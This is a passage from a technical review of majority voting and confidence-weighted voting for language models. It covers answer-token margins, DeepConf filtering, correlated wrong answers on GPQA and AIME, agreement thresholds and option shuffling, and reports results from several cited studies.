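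The study fixed its predictions in advance and tested them on 69 questions not used in earlier analysis. It looked only at dissenting samples, those whose answer differed from the most common answer to the question. Their median margin was at least 20.4 nats, or odds of more than 700 million to one, and at least 75.5% of them had margins above 10 nats, or 22,000 to one. If the model were undecided at the moment of answering, these margins should have been small.

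At odds like these, averaging the model's probabilities gives nearly the same estimate as counting votes. Most of the variation between samples must arise earlier, during the reasoning, so scoring the last token more precisely cannot reduce it. Up to a quarter of the dissenting samples had smaller margins, so averaging could still change a close vote. The measurement also covers only one model, which has no special training for reasoning.

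Answer-token margins make poor voting weights too. Across all questions, 82.0% of correct samples and 76.2% of incorrect ones had margins above 10 nats. But when the study compared correct and incorrect samples for the same question, the difference was −1.4 points, with a 95% interval from −5.0 to 2.1. High margins are slightly more common on questions the model tends to get right, which doesn't help in choosing between two answers to the same question.

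Althoubi found that the signal can reverse, so that a more certain answer token counts as evidence of an error. In a formula fitted to predict correctness from six signals, the answer's log-probability had a weight of +0.129 for Qwen3-8B with reasoning off and −0.176 with reasoning on. For the 32-billion-parameter version, the weight was negative in both modes, though much closer to zero with reasoning off.

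Averaging over the whole trace instead of reading its last token creates a different problem, because the average mostly measures how predictable the prose is. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, a trace had about 602 tokens, of which the answer was one. Leaving out the answer changed the average entropy per token, a measure of uncertainty, only from 0.2232 to 0.2237 nats.

### Weighting each vote

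The oldest form of weighted voting weights each vote by the probability of the whole trace, which counts that probability twice. A high-probability trace already appears more often in the sample, so weighting it by its probability makes its expected contribution proportional to the square of that probability. In the earlier example, one trace with a probability of 0.10 led to the answer 40, and twenty traces with a probability of 0.02 each led to 25. The answer 25 wins a plain vote by 0.40 to 0.10, but with probability weights, 40 wins by 0.10² = 0.010 to 20 × 0.02² = 0.008.

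*Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (2026) also distinguishes likely transcripts from answers that many transcripts support. Its method samples several traces, then writes one answer by choosing tokens that have support across all of them. This extends averaged scoring to answers longer than one letter.

In 2022 Wang and colleagues tested several ways of weighting votes with PaLM-540B. On GSM8K, accuracy was 59.9% with raw trace probabilities as weights, 74.1% with length-normalised probabilities, and 74.4% with a plain vote. Length normalisation takes the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so a trace no longer loses weight for being long. These weights varied so little between traces that they hardly affected the vote. Dividing each answer's total weight by its number of votes reduced accuracy to 22.1%, because an answer with one vote could then beat an answer with thirty.

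Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, obtained better results by asking the model to grade its own work. After each trace, they added a short prompt asking for a rating of 0 or 1 and used the probability of the token 1, known as P(True), as the trace's score. They then weighted each trace's vote in proportion to exp(c/τ), where c is the score and the constant τ controls how strongly differences in confidence count. When τ is very large, the result is a plain vote, and when it is close to zero, the answer from the most confident trace is chosen.

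In the five-trace example, τ = 1 gives A a total of 4.96 and B 4.69, so A wins, as in the plain vote. With τ = 0.5, B wins by 11.0 to 8.3. The right τ also depends on the scale of the scores. Taubenfeld and colleagues found that using ratings from 0 to 100 with τ = 1 made accuracy 1.4% worse than a plain vote of ten, since a trace rated 95 then counts 148 times as much as one rated 90.

They tested nine open models with 2 to 123 billion parameters on four benchmarks and tuned τ for each model on a tenth of the questions. Gains are percentages of a plain vote's accuracy with the same number of samples, so a gain of 1.1% would raise an accuracy of 70% to 70.8%.

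| Confidence score | Gain with 5 samples | Gain with 10 samples | Plain votes needed to match 10 weighted ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating of 0 or 1 | 0.4% | 0.2% | 11.1 |
| Rating from 0 to 100 | 0.8% | 0.4% | 14.4 |
| Length-normalised trace probability | 1.1% | 0.8% | 14.6 |
| P(True) | 1.6% | 1.1% | 18.6 |

A good voting weight has to separate right from wrong answers to the same question. Suppose a model is right 95% of the time on easy questions and 5% of the time on hard ones. Scoring every answer to an easy question 0.95 and every answer to a hard one 0.05 is perfectly calibrated, meaning that the scores match the actual rates of success. But these scores are useless as voting weights, because all traces for one question get the same weight. Taubenfeld and colleagues took pairs of answers to one question, one right and one wrong, and counted how often the right one had the higher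 score. With P(True), the right answer scored higher in 62.3% of pairs, where chance would give 50%. With the 0-or-1 rating, it scored higher in only 52.2%, although that rating had the smallest calibration error of the four.

Much of the benefit came from breaking ties. Using P(True) only to settle tied votes improved results by 1.3% with five samples and 0.7% with ten, compared with 1.6% and 1.1% for full weighting. A yes/no question with an odd number of valid votes can't end in a tie, so tie-breaking adds nothing there.

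### Filtering traces by confidence

*Deep Think with Confidence* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced DeepConf, which discards the least confident traces before voting. It calculates confidence from the probabilities of the most likely tokens at each step, and the score is high when the model concentrates its probability on a few of them. The researchers generated 4,096 traces per problem, drew 512 for each vote, and repeated the draw 64 times.

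Weighting votes by average confidence, without filtering, did not improve the average score across 23 combinations of model and benchmark, which was 83.0% with or without the weighting. Keeping only the most confident tenth of the traces, about 51, raised the average to between 83.9% and 84.6% for most ways of measuring confidence. The table shows the results on GPQA, the only four-option test in the set.

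| Model | Plain vote (%) | Weighted, no filter (%) | Top tenth by whole trace (%) | Top tenth by last 2,048 tokens (%) | Top tenth by weakest passages (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B | 72.5 | 72.5 | 71.6 | 74.0 | 70.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 63.8 | 63.8 | 63.9 | 65.7 | 62.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 72.2 | 72.3 | 73.3 | 72.5 | 70.0 |

Filtering by the end of the trace helped all three models by 0.3 to 1.9 points, while filtering by its weakest passages hurt all three by 1.1 to 2.2. A user would have to know in advance which measure to choose.

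The largest gains and losses were on mathematics competitions. Filtering by the last 2,048 tokens raised DeepSeek-8B's accuracy from 69.6% to 83.9% on one contest, but lowered Qwen3-8B's from 82.6% to 75.7% on AIME 2025. Fu and colleagues attribute the losses to problems where the most confident traces agree on a wrong answer. The best-known result, a rise from 97.0% to 99.9% for gpt-oss-120b on AIME 2025, is a difference of less than one problem out of 30. The 64 repeats don't make this result more certain, because they all use the same problems and stored traces.

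DeepConf can also stop a trace partway through when its confidence drops, which saves up to 84.7% of the tokens used by 512 full traces. Part of that saving comes from ordinary early stopping. For Qwen3-32B on AIME 2024, 512 votes per problem used 200 million tokens. Cutting off weak traces reduced this to 140 million, and ending the vote once agreement reached 95% reduced it to 66 million.

In a later test on web-browsing tasks, *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (2026) reports 43.8% for the best DeepConf variant and 43.2% for majority voting.

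### The 280-combination test

In September 2026 Althoubi published the broadest test of weighted voting so far. It applied seven weighting methods to the same eight models and five benchmarks as the comparison with single samples described earlier, for 280 combinations. Six methods each weighted votes by a single signal: a probe of the model's internal state, token entropy, the answer's log-probability, trace length, agreement, or the number of hedging words. The seventh combined all six signals. Each vote used eight samples.

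With 280 comparisons, about 14 would pass a 5% significance test by luck. Althoubi therefore applied the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which sets a much stricter threshold for each comparison when there are many. Only five combinations passed the test before the correction, and none beat plain voting after it.

Weighted and plain voting gave the same answer in 98.5% of 65,576 cases. In the other 1,010, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time. Some of the matches were inevitable because one method weights votes by agreement, which can only reinforce the leading answer. Excluding that method would lower the share of matching answers only to about 98.2%.

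The test could not have detected a small gain in a single combination. On the 198 GPQA questions, a disagreement rate of 1.5% means about three changed answers. Even if the weighted vote were right on all three and the plain vote wrong, a two-sided sign test would give p = 0.25. To pass the corrected threshold, the weighted vote would have to win at least 14 disagreements without losing any. The weighted vote scored slightly higher on average, by 0.15 points on the 500-problem benchmark and 0.61 on the 90-problem one. The result rules out large, dependable gains from these weights, but not gains of a few tenths of a point.

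### Why the studies seem to disagree

Taubenfeld and colleagues report gains of about 1%, which they could measure precisely because they pooled roughly 150,000 results. With ten samples, the 95% interval for the gain from P(True) was 0.96% to 1.10%. Althoubi tested each combination separately, on 83 to 500 problems. A true gain of half a point would be statistically significant in the pooled analysis but undetectable in the separate tests.

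Tuning also differed. Taubenfeld and colleagues chose τ using labelled questions from the same four benchmarks they used to measure the gains. Althoubi fitted the combined score on MATH-500 and applied it to four other benchmarks, where it was no better than simple agreement at telling right answers from wrong ones. Someone who has labelled questions similar to the ones they want answered can expect results closer to those of Taubenfeld and colleagues. The models differed too. Taubenfeld and colleagues used instruction-tuned models from 2024, while half of Althoubi's eight were reasoning models.

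DeepConf's gains are consistent with Althoubi's result. Fu and colleagues also found that weighting alone changed nothing, and their gains came from filtering, which Althoubi did not test. Keeping only the top tenth of traces requires many samples, because with eight it would leave a single trace and nothing to vote on.

The middle of the trace may provide a more promising signal. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) describes cutting a trace partway through, generating the rest again, and checking whether the same answer comes back. In tests of five reasoning models on four mathematics and science benchmarks, correct answers came back more often than wrong ones, and weighting votes by this signal matched plain voting's best accuracy with a median of 4.6 times fewer tokens. This fits the answer-token measurements, since a new continuation can still change the answer before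 the reasoning has settled it.

### Cost and access

| Method | Text to generate | Access needed | Further requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter scoring | none | probabilities of the option letters | several option orders, to offset position preferences |
| Full-text scoring | none | probability of every token in each option | a rule for length |
| Plain vote | n traces | text only | answer extraction |
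| Averaged scoring | n traces | option probabilities at the end of each trace | a fixed place for the answer letter |
| P(True) weighting | n traces, plus one token each | probability of the rating token | labelled questions for tuning τ |
| Confidence filtering | many traces | token probabilities throughout each trace | a choice of measure and cut-off |

Users of a service that returns only text can still count plain votes, regenerate parts of traces, or weight votes by confidence ratings that the model writes out. Services that return probabilities may limit them to a few tokens per position. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* had access to the top five tokens and could measure the margin exactly in 12,344 of 12,672 samples. In another 261, the top five included fewer than two option letters, so the study could only give a lower limit on the margin. Five tokens can never cover all the letters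 on a ten-option test.

P(True) requires little extra computation if the software can continue from the stored trace. Taubenfeld and colleagues put the extra work at about 20 prompt tokens and one generated token, compared with hundreds of tokens for the trace. If the software can't continue from the stored trace, the model has to process the whole trace again. *VecCISC* (2026) describes a design that requires more computation, in which a separate language model reads and scores traces. To reduce the number of calls, it groups similar traces and scores only representatives of each group.

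### When direct scoring is the sensible choice

Direct scoring works best when the possible answers are few and known, each can be a single token, and the question needs little reasoning. Sorting messages into two categories is a typical case. One pass gives the exact probability the model assigns to each answer, while a vote would need dozens of samples to estimate it roughly. The user can also set a threshold other than one half, such as accepting "safe" only when its probability is above 0.99.

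Scoring by probabilities is especially useful for rare answers, such as the wrong "yes" in the earlier example about two medicines, which dozens of samples could easily miss. If the model answers without reasoning, a single reading of its probabilities shows the 5% chance of that "yes".

For small models, skipping the reasoning may reduce accuracy only slightly, even on knowledge tests. The eight models Molfese and colleagues tested averaged 60.5% on MMLU-Redux with letter scoring and five worked examples, and 60.3% when they reasoned before answering, with no examples. On OpenBookQA, a school science test, the averages were 74.8% and 72.6%. The examples may explain part of this result, and the researchers limited outputs to 512 tokens, which leaves little room for long reasoning.

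On problems that need several steps, the direct probabilities reflect a guess made before any reasoning. They also describe the wrong system if users will see a model that reasons first, because the most likely answer can change after reasoning. In these cases, even a two-option question needs sampled traces. If the option probabilities at the end of those traces are available without extra computation, averaging them is a reasonable way to break ties, but it will seldom change a clear vote.

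## When the most frequent answer is wrong

Wang and colleagues hypothesized that correct traces tend to agree on an answer while incorrect ones tend to reach different answers. Between July and September 2026, four studies tested this on GPQA Diamond, the hardest subset of GPQA (198 questions), and found that incorrect traces often agree on a wrong answer too.

### Questions that voting makes worse

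In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Utkarsh Bahuguna sampled two small models 64 times on each GPQA Diamond question, then compared the average accuracy of one sample on that question with the accuracy of a majority vote over 64 samples.

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy, one sample | 34.2% | 27.3% |
| Average accuracy, vote of 64 | 36.9% | 31.3% |
| Questions on which voting lowered accuracy | 112 (56.6%) | 130 (65.7%) |
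| Largest loss on one question | 47 points | 46 points |
| Largest gain on one question | 66 points | 70 points |

Voting lowered accuracy on most questions but raised the average, because the gains were larger than the losses. A large vote pushes accuracy on each question towards 0% or 100%. If the correct answer is not the most probable one, its single-sample accuracy must be below 50%, so voting can lower accuracy by less than 50 points. If the correct answer is the most probable one, its probability may be only just over 25% on a four-option question, so the gain can be almost 75 points. On a yes/no question, the gain and the loss are both less than 50 points.

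Suppose a model answers ten questions. On six of them, it is right 15% of the time and its most frequent answer is wrong. On the other four, it is right 50% of the time and its most frequent answer is correct. Voting over many samples pushes accuracy toward 0% on the six and toward 100% on the four, so average accuracy rises from 29% to about 40% even though most questions get worse.

The headline figures count any decline in accuracy as harm, so a question that falls from 2% to 0% counts as much as one that falls from 47% to 0%. With 64 samples, almost every question that the vote gets wrong counts as harmed, as long as at least one sample was correct. The harm rate therefore measures nearly the same thing as the vote's error rate. The vote was wrong on 63.1% of questions for Qwen and 68.7% for Llama, only slightly more than the shares counted as harmed.

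A model with no knowledge would score even worse on this measure. If it favours A, as in the earlier example, unlimited votes lower accuracy on the 75% of questions where A is wrong. Llama's single-sample accuracy was close to guessing, so its harm rate of 65.7% is unsurprising, as Bahuguna acknowledges. The number of questions that lost more than, say, ten percentage points of accuracy would be more informative.

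Bahuguna formed the hypotheses on 47 questions and tested them on the other 151. Voting lowered Qwen's accuracy on 60.3% of those 151 questions. Another 14 showed no change and counted as unharmed. Qwen's average accuracy on the 151 stayed at 31.8%, so all of its average gain came from the first 47 questions, which were easier for it.

### Agreement as a sign that an answer is right

Someone using a model can see how strongly the samples agree, but not which questions voting has made worse. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) examines whether agreement predicts correctness. It uses 265,000 samples that 53 students on a graduate course collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models on GPQA Diamond and AIME. Each entry in the data is one student's 50 samples on one question. The table shows results for GPQA.

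| Model | Average agreement | Vote accuracy | Entries with at least 80% agreement | Share of those that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 76% | 40% | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 82% | 52% | 62% | 36% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, told to reason step by step | 79% | 58% | 59% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89% | 48% | 77% | 48% |

GPT-4.1's samples agreed with each other more than the smaller models' samples did, but GPT-4.1 was slightly less accurate than GPT-4.1 mini. Zhang and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that all 50 samples agreed in 227 of GPT-4.1's 450 GPQA entries, but the unanimous answer was correct in only 59% of those 227.

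Ding also calculated the rank correlation between agreement and whether the vote was right, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Across 12 combinations of model, prompt and test, it ranged from 0.20 (GPT-4.1 on GPQA) to 0.59.

The 48% error rate is for prompts that did not ask GPT-4.1 to reason step by step, so it may not apply to votes over reasoning traces. On the same questions, asking GPT-4.1 mini to reason cut its error rate at high agreement from 39% to 28%. Ding did not run this comparison for GPT-4.1 itself.

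The student data has other limits. The students wrote their own prompts, may have shared code, and did not record the model version or the date. Some GPQA questions may have a wrong answer key. Ding repeated part of the test on 48 questions with fixed versions of the models and 20 samples each. Vote accuracy was 48% for both models, but average agreement was 89% for GPT-4.1 and 82% for GPT-4.1 mini. This supports the finding that GPT-4.1's answers agreed more without being more accurate, though the repeat was too small to confirm that its agreement was a worse predictor.

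The errors were also too consistent to be sampling noise. Several students tested most questions. On 28% of the GPQA questions, every student who tested GPT-4.1 found that at least 80% of the samples agreed but at most 30% were correct.

In a smaller test with ten samples per question, Ding found that high-agreement answers were wrong 43% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5, 20% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. A threshold of 80% agreement therefore carries a different risk for each model, and anyone relying on it has to measure that risk on questions with known answers.

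### Four possible answers and a thousand

Agreement predicted correctness better on AIME, where the answer can be any whole number from 0 to 999, than on GPQA, where each question has four options. For GPT-4.1, the correlation was 0.31 on AIME and 0.20 on GPQA. For GPT-4.1 mini without step-by-step prompting, it was between 0.52 and 0.59 on AIME and between 0.26 and 0.35 on GPQA. Low agreement is a better warning of a wrong answer on AIME because unrelated mistakes match less often when there are more possible answers.

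High agreement was still unreliable on AIME. Zhang and colleagues found that the vote was correct in only 42% of the 20% of GPT-4.1's entries with the highest agreement, compared with 17% of all its AIME entries. The two tests also differ in subject and difficulty, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the number of answers.

A small answer set also limits any confidence signal because some correct answers are lucky guesses. Althoubi calculates this limit for a model that either knows the answer or guesses evenly among the options. If the model's accuracy is a and a guess is correct with probability c, the share of questions it knows is k = (a − c)/(1 − c), the guessing-corrected accuracy from earlier.

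Now take one correct and one wrong answer at random and ask how often the correct one has the higher confidence score. At best, a known answer always scores higher than a wrong one. A lucky guess looks the same as an unlucky one, so it scores higher only half the time. The limit is therefore

k/a + ½ × (1 − k)c/a.

For a model with 75% accuracy, this limit is 83% on a yes/no test, 94% with four options and 98% with ten. Even if agreement separated knowledge from guessing perfectly, it would identify correct answers less well on a yes/no test than on a ten-option test. In Althoubi's results, the signal stayed below its limit for all eight models on both multiple-choice tests, so guessing was not its only weakness.

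### A stable preference for one wrong option

If a model strongly prefers one wrong option on a question, independent samples will agree on it. Zhang and colleagues measured how much of the agreement in wrong votes this explains:

1. Set aside one batch of samples in which a wrong answer won.
2. Use the other batches on the same question to estimate how often the model is right and how it divides its errors among the wrong answers.
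3. Simulate independent votes with those probabilities, and keep the simulated batches in which a wrong answer wins.
4. Divide the average agreement in the simulated wrong votes by the average agreement in the real ones.

When it used the students' data, the simulation reproduced 81% to 93% of the agreement for the GPT-4.1 models on GPQA and 59% to 78% on AIME. When Zhang and colleagues instead spread the simulated errors evenly over the wrong answers, it reproduced only 34% to 55%. This is direct evidence against the assumption that wrong answers scatter.

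In newly collected data from five open models, with four batches of 32 samples on each question, the simulation reproduced 100% to 101% of the agreement on GPQA and 101% to 106% on AIME. Some figures slightly exceed 100% because a preference estimated from a few batches looks stronger than it is.

Zhang and colleagues say that they can't separate the effect of the model family from that of the protocol, because the GPT-4.1 results all came from students with different prompts, while the open-model results all came from one fixed prompt. The difference between GPT-4.1 and the open models therefore may not mean that they make errors in different ways.

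The protocol alone could produce the gap. Suppose half the students' prompts lead a model to answer B every time, the other half lead it to answer C every time, and both answers are wrong. Each batch of 50 samples then has 100% agreement. A simulation that pools the two groups splits its votes between B and C, so the winner gets about 56% of them on average. The simulation would greatly underestimate the real agreement, even though each student's samples were independent.

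Samples drawn from an unchanged model with a fixed prompt are independent, so any model should give a figure near 100%. Zhang and colleagues also simulated the case where the preferred wrong answer could vary between batches, and the simulation produced more than enough agreement to close the gap on AIME. Someone would have to sample GPT-4.1 repeatedly with one prompt to settle the question.

Majority voting does not show why a model gives a particular wrong answer most often. The cause could be a plausible but mistaken argument, something in the training data, the position of the option or an error in the answer key.

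### Reasoning makes wrong answers match more often

The earlier formula for three votes used M, the probability that two wrong answers to the same question match. Althoubi estimated M for Qwen3 models with 8 and 32 billion parameters. Users can switch these models' reasoning on or off without changing the weights, so training and size can't explain differences between the two modes of the same model.

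If a question has n wrong samples, and nₐ of them give the wrong answer a, the estimate is

M = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / [n(n − 1)].

For example, if four wrong samples say B, one says C and one says D, M is (4 × 3)/(6 × 5) = 0.40. Althoubi drew eight samples per question and averaged M over the questions with at least two wrong samples.

The table also gives the single-sample accuracy above which three votes beat one on a question. Subtracting q from the three-vote formula leaves q(1 − q)[q − M(1 − q)], which is positive when q is above M/(1 + M).

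| Test | Model | M, reasoning off | M, reasoning on | Accuracy needed, off | Accuracy needed, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (4 options) | 8B | 0.650 | 0.771 | 39% | 44% |
| GPQA Diamond (4 options) | 32B | 0.609 | 0.744 | 38% | 43% |
| MMLU-Pro (10 options) | 8B | 0.601 | 0.748 | 38% | 43% |
| MMLU-Pro (10 options) | 32B | 0.590 | 0.771 | 37% | 44% |
| MATH-500 (open-ended) | 8B | 0.379 | 0.509 | 27% | 34% |
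| MATH-500 (open-ended) | 32B | 0.297 | 0.487 | 23% | 33% |

If errors were spread evenly across the wrong options, the thresholds would be 25% on GPQA and 10% on MMLU-Pro, a harder ten-option version of MMLU. With the measured values, both thresholds are much closer to the 50% required for a yes/no question. MMLU-Pro has nine wrong options per question, but wrong answers matched each other about as often as if there were only 1.3 to 1.7 equally likely wrong options. These thresholds use an average M, so the threshold for a particular question may be higher or lower.

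M was higher with reasoning on in all ten comparisons, which also included two sets of competition problems. This could be because reasoning leaves a harder set of questions unsolved and errors on hard questions match more often anyway. To check, Althoubi repeated the analysis on questions where the model made at least two errors in both modes. M was still higher with reasoning in all nine comparisons that had enough questions, and the median increase was 0.12, compared with 0.13 before.

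Althoubi also argues that a preference for certain option positions can't explain the increase, because the weights and the prompt were the same in both modes. This argument is less certain, since reasoning could change how strongly a position preference affects the final answer. But a position preference could not explain the increase on MATH-500, which has no options.

Reasoning also reduced the number of questions on which the spread of errors matters. When more than half of the samples are correct, the correct answer wins however the errors are spread. Althoubi found that switching reasoning on cut the share of GPQA questions with fewer than half of the samples correct from 47.0% to 33.9% for the 8B model and from 38.8% to 27.3% for the 32B model. The average share over all ten comparisons fell from 36.9% to 13.6%.

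When only a minority of samples were correct, but at least one was, voting chose the correct answer 9.8% of the time for Althoubi's four reasoning models and 14.4% of the time for the four others. The difference is in the direction expected from higher values of M, but it could be due to chance (p = 0.10). Voting may therefore help reasoning models less when most of their samples are wrong, but this happens to them much less often. The two effects roughly offset each other, which helps explain why voting removed a similar share of errors on MATH-500 in both groups.

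### Agreement thresholds

If the model's most likely answer is wrong, drawing more samples can't correct it. Averaging option probabilities over traces can't either, because it only measures the answer distribution more exactly. An agreement threshold doesn't help because it leaves that distribution unchanged.

Bahuguna tested a rule that draws eight samples and accepts the leading answer if at least six agree, and otherwise takes a vote of 64. Its accuracy was 36.8% for Qwen and 31.2% for Llama, compared with 36.9% and 31.3% for always using 64 votes. The rule used fewer samples, 40 per question for Qwen and 46 for Llama, but none of the 22 versions tested was meaningfully more accurate than a fixed vote.

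A rule that always picked the best number of samples for each question would have scored 48.6% for Qwen and 44.0% for Llama. These figures are probably four or five points too high, because Bahuguna used the same samples to choose the best number and to measure its accuracy. On questions where the mode is wrong, even this rule can only keep the number of samples small, which leaves a correct answer some chance of winning the vote.

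To do that, the rule would need to know when the mode is wrong, and agreement gave little indication of this:

| Agreement among the 64 samples | Qwen vote correct | Llama vote correct |
|---|---|---|
| Below 50% | 33.9% | 30.4% |
| 50% to 75% | 27.7% | 33.3% |
| 75% or more | 52.5% | 28.6% |

Llama's votes were no more accurate when its samples agreed strongly. Bahuguna has no explanation for this.

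A threshold can also be used to choose which questions to leave unanswered, and the benefit depends on the model. In Ding's data, rejecting every GPQA entry with less than 80% agreement would have cut GPT-4.1's error rate only from 52% to 48%, while discarding 23% of the entries. For GPT-4.1 mini with step-by-step prompting, it would have cut the error rate from 42% to 28%, while discarding 41%.

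Passing low-agreement questions to a larger model did not help in Ding's simulation, because the largest GPT-4.1 model was no more accurate than the middle one, GPT-4.1 mini. Starting with GPT-4.1 nano and moving up through the larger models gave at most 36% accuracy, while using GPT-4.1 mini for every question gave 40%.

### Shuffling the options between samples

Some models favour an option because of its position or letter. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) measured how often eight models chose option A on a two-option test. The options were shuffled, so a model without a preference should choose A about half the time. GPT-3.5 Turbo chose it 76% of the time and Qwen2.5-3B 21%, while GPT-4o, Phi-4 and Qwen2.5-14B were within two percentage points of 50%.

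If every sample sees the options in the same order, a preference for certain positions affects every vote in the same direction, and more samples can't remove it. Shuffling the options between samples averages the answer distribution over the different orders. The program must then map each letter back to its option before counting the votes.

Suppose a model choosing between two options picks the correct one 70% of the time when it is listed first and 45% when it is listed second. If the correct option is always second, a large vote returns the wrong answer. If the options are shuffled so that half the samples use each order, the correct option has an average probability of 57.5% and wins. Shuffling can also turn a correct vote into a wrong one. If the probabilities are 60% and 30%, the correct option wins when it is always first but loses with shuffling, because its average is 45%.

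Covering all 24 orders of four options would take more samples than most votes use. Four rotations of the list would put every option in every position once, although each option would keep mostly the same neighbours. *SCOPE* (2025) describes PriDe, a method that needs less computation. It estimates a model's preference for each letter from 5% of the data and corrects for it.

Ding tested the effect of shuffling the answer options on 48 GPQA questions, with 50 samples for each of three orders. The majority answer was the same option in all three orders on only 35% of the questions for GPT-4.1 mini and 56% for GPT-4.1. Both models chose D about 15% of the time, whichever option was there. A substantial part of the agreement among each model's samples therefore depended on the order of the options.

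Vote accuracy also fell after shuffling, from 50% to 29% for GPT-4.1 mini and from 46% to 39% for GPT-4.1. A bias against D can't easily explain this, because each letter was correct equally often in the original order. The drop could be due to chance, since the confidence intervals overlap, or the training data might have included some questions in their original order. Ding measured accuracy separately for each order, so the result doesn't show how a vote that combined the orders would have scored.

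*PageRecall* (2026) combined majority voting with reordered options in a system that answers multiple-choice questions about scientific papers. The system had chosen D, the last option, on 22 of 50 test questions. The revised version asked each question with three option orders and took a majority vote, keeping the original answer if all three differed. On a separate development set, accuracy rose from 85.4% to 90.2%. Only two answers changed, both from wrong to right and both away from the overused letter, so this is weak evidence for the size of the benefit.

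On other tests, position explained few of the errors. *Senses Wide Shut* (2026) asked models six-option questions about videos, with the options in three random orders. Some questions were deliberately misleading, and between 75% and 95% of those got no correct answer in any order. The models chose a wrong option for its content, which shuffling doesn't change. Ku found no meaningful effect from shuffling on the LSAT, where the larger models already gave unanimous answers to most questions.

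However, average accuracy is a poor test of position preference. *Enhancing Clinical Multiple-Choice Questions Benchmarks with Knowledge Graph Guided Distractor Generation* (2025) found that shuffling the answer options changed average accuracy by less than one point for DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-7B. If correct answers are already spread over the positions, a new random order helps on some questions and hurts on others, so the average changes little. A better check is to ask each question in several orders and count how often the chosen option changes.

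### Varying the prompt or the model

Changing the prompt can also change the most probable answer. Zhang and colleagues compared pairs of 50-sample batches that different students had drawn from GPT-4.1 mini on the same question. The most frequent answer differed in 40% of the GPQA pairs. Even when at least 98% of the first batch agreed, the second batch had a different most frequent answer 17% of the time. Sampling noise could hardly ever reverse such a large majority, so the students' setups must have had different answer distributions. Their prompts are the most likely reason, although unrecorded settings or model versions could also have contributed.

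A vote over several prompts estimates the mode of a mixture of answer distributions. Using several prompts helps if they lead to different wrong answers but often to the same correct one, though it can hurt if the added prompts are less accurate than the original.

Nitarach (2026) tested this in *Model Capability Dominates* with gpt-oss-120b on 50 olympiad mathematics problems, using eight votes per problem. With one prompt for all eight votes, the system solved an average of 39.3 problems over 21 runs, with a standard deviation of 1.7. With three different mixtures of four prompts, it solved 40, 40 and 38. The other prompts suggested strategies such as trying small cases or working backwards. When each of these was used alone, the system solved between 36 and 39.

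Each mixture was run only once, and all three scores are within normal variation for the single prompt, so the test shows neither a benefit nor a loss. Nitarach explains the result by reporting that errors were already uncorrelated, or negatively correlated, at a high temperature. But the correlation formula gives −1/(n − 1) for n votes whatever the answers are, so it can't show whether the errors were correlated.

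In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026), verdicts on whether proofs were valid were more accurate and consistent with 12 different prompts than with 12 repeats of the best single prompt. This held even though the researchers gave the repeated prompt an advantage by choosing its voting threshold after seeing the results. Merging all 12 prompts into one long prompt worked only about as well as the basic prompt. The separate prompts asked for different kinds of checks, so one could find a flaw that another missed, whereas repeating a prompt t
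ends to miss the same flaws each time.

Simply rewording the question may change much less. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* cites a 2026 study in which Xiang Zhang, Gondara and Novikova tested GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on financial questions. The models answered about nine in ten correctly, but 60% of their errors had at least 80% agreement across rewordings that kept the question's meaning. Of those high-agreement errors, 77.7% were identical in every version.

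Using several models changes the distribution of answers further, but models from different companies can still tend to choose the same wrong option. Ding compared GPT-4.1 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 46 GPQA questions. Both were wrong on 14 questions, and they chose the same wrong option on 10 of those. If their errors had been unrelated apart from each model's general tendency to pick certain letters, they would have matched on about five.
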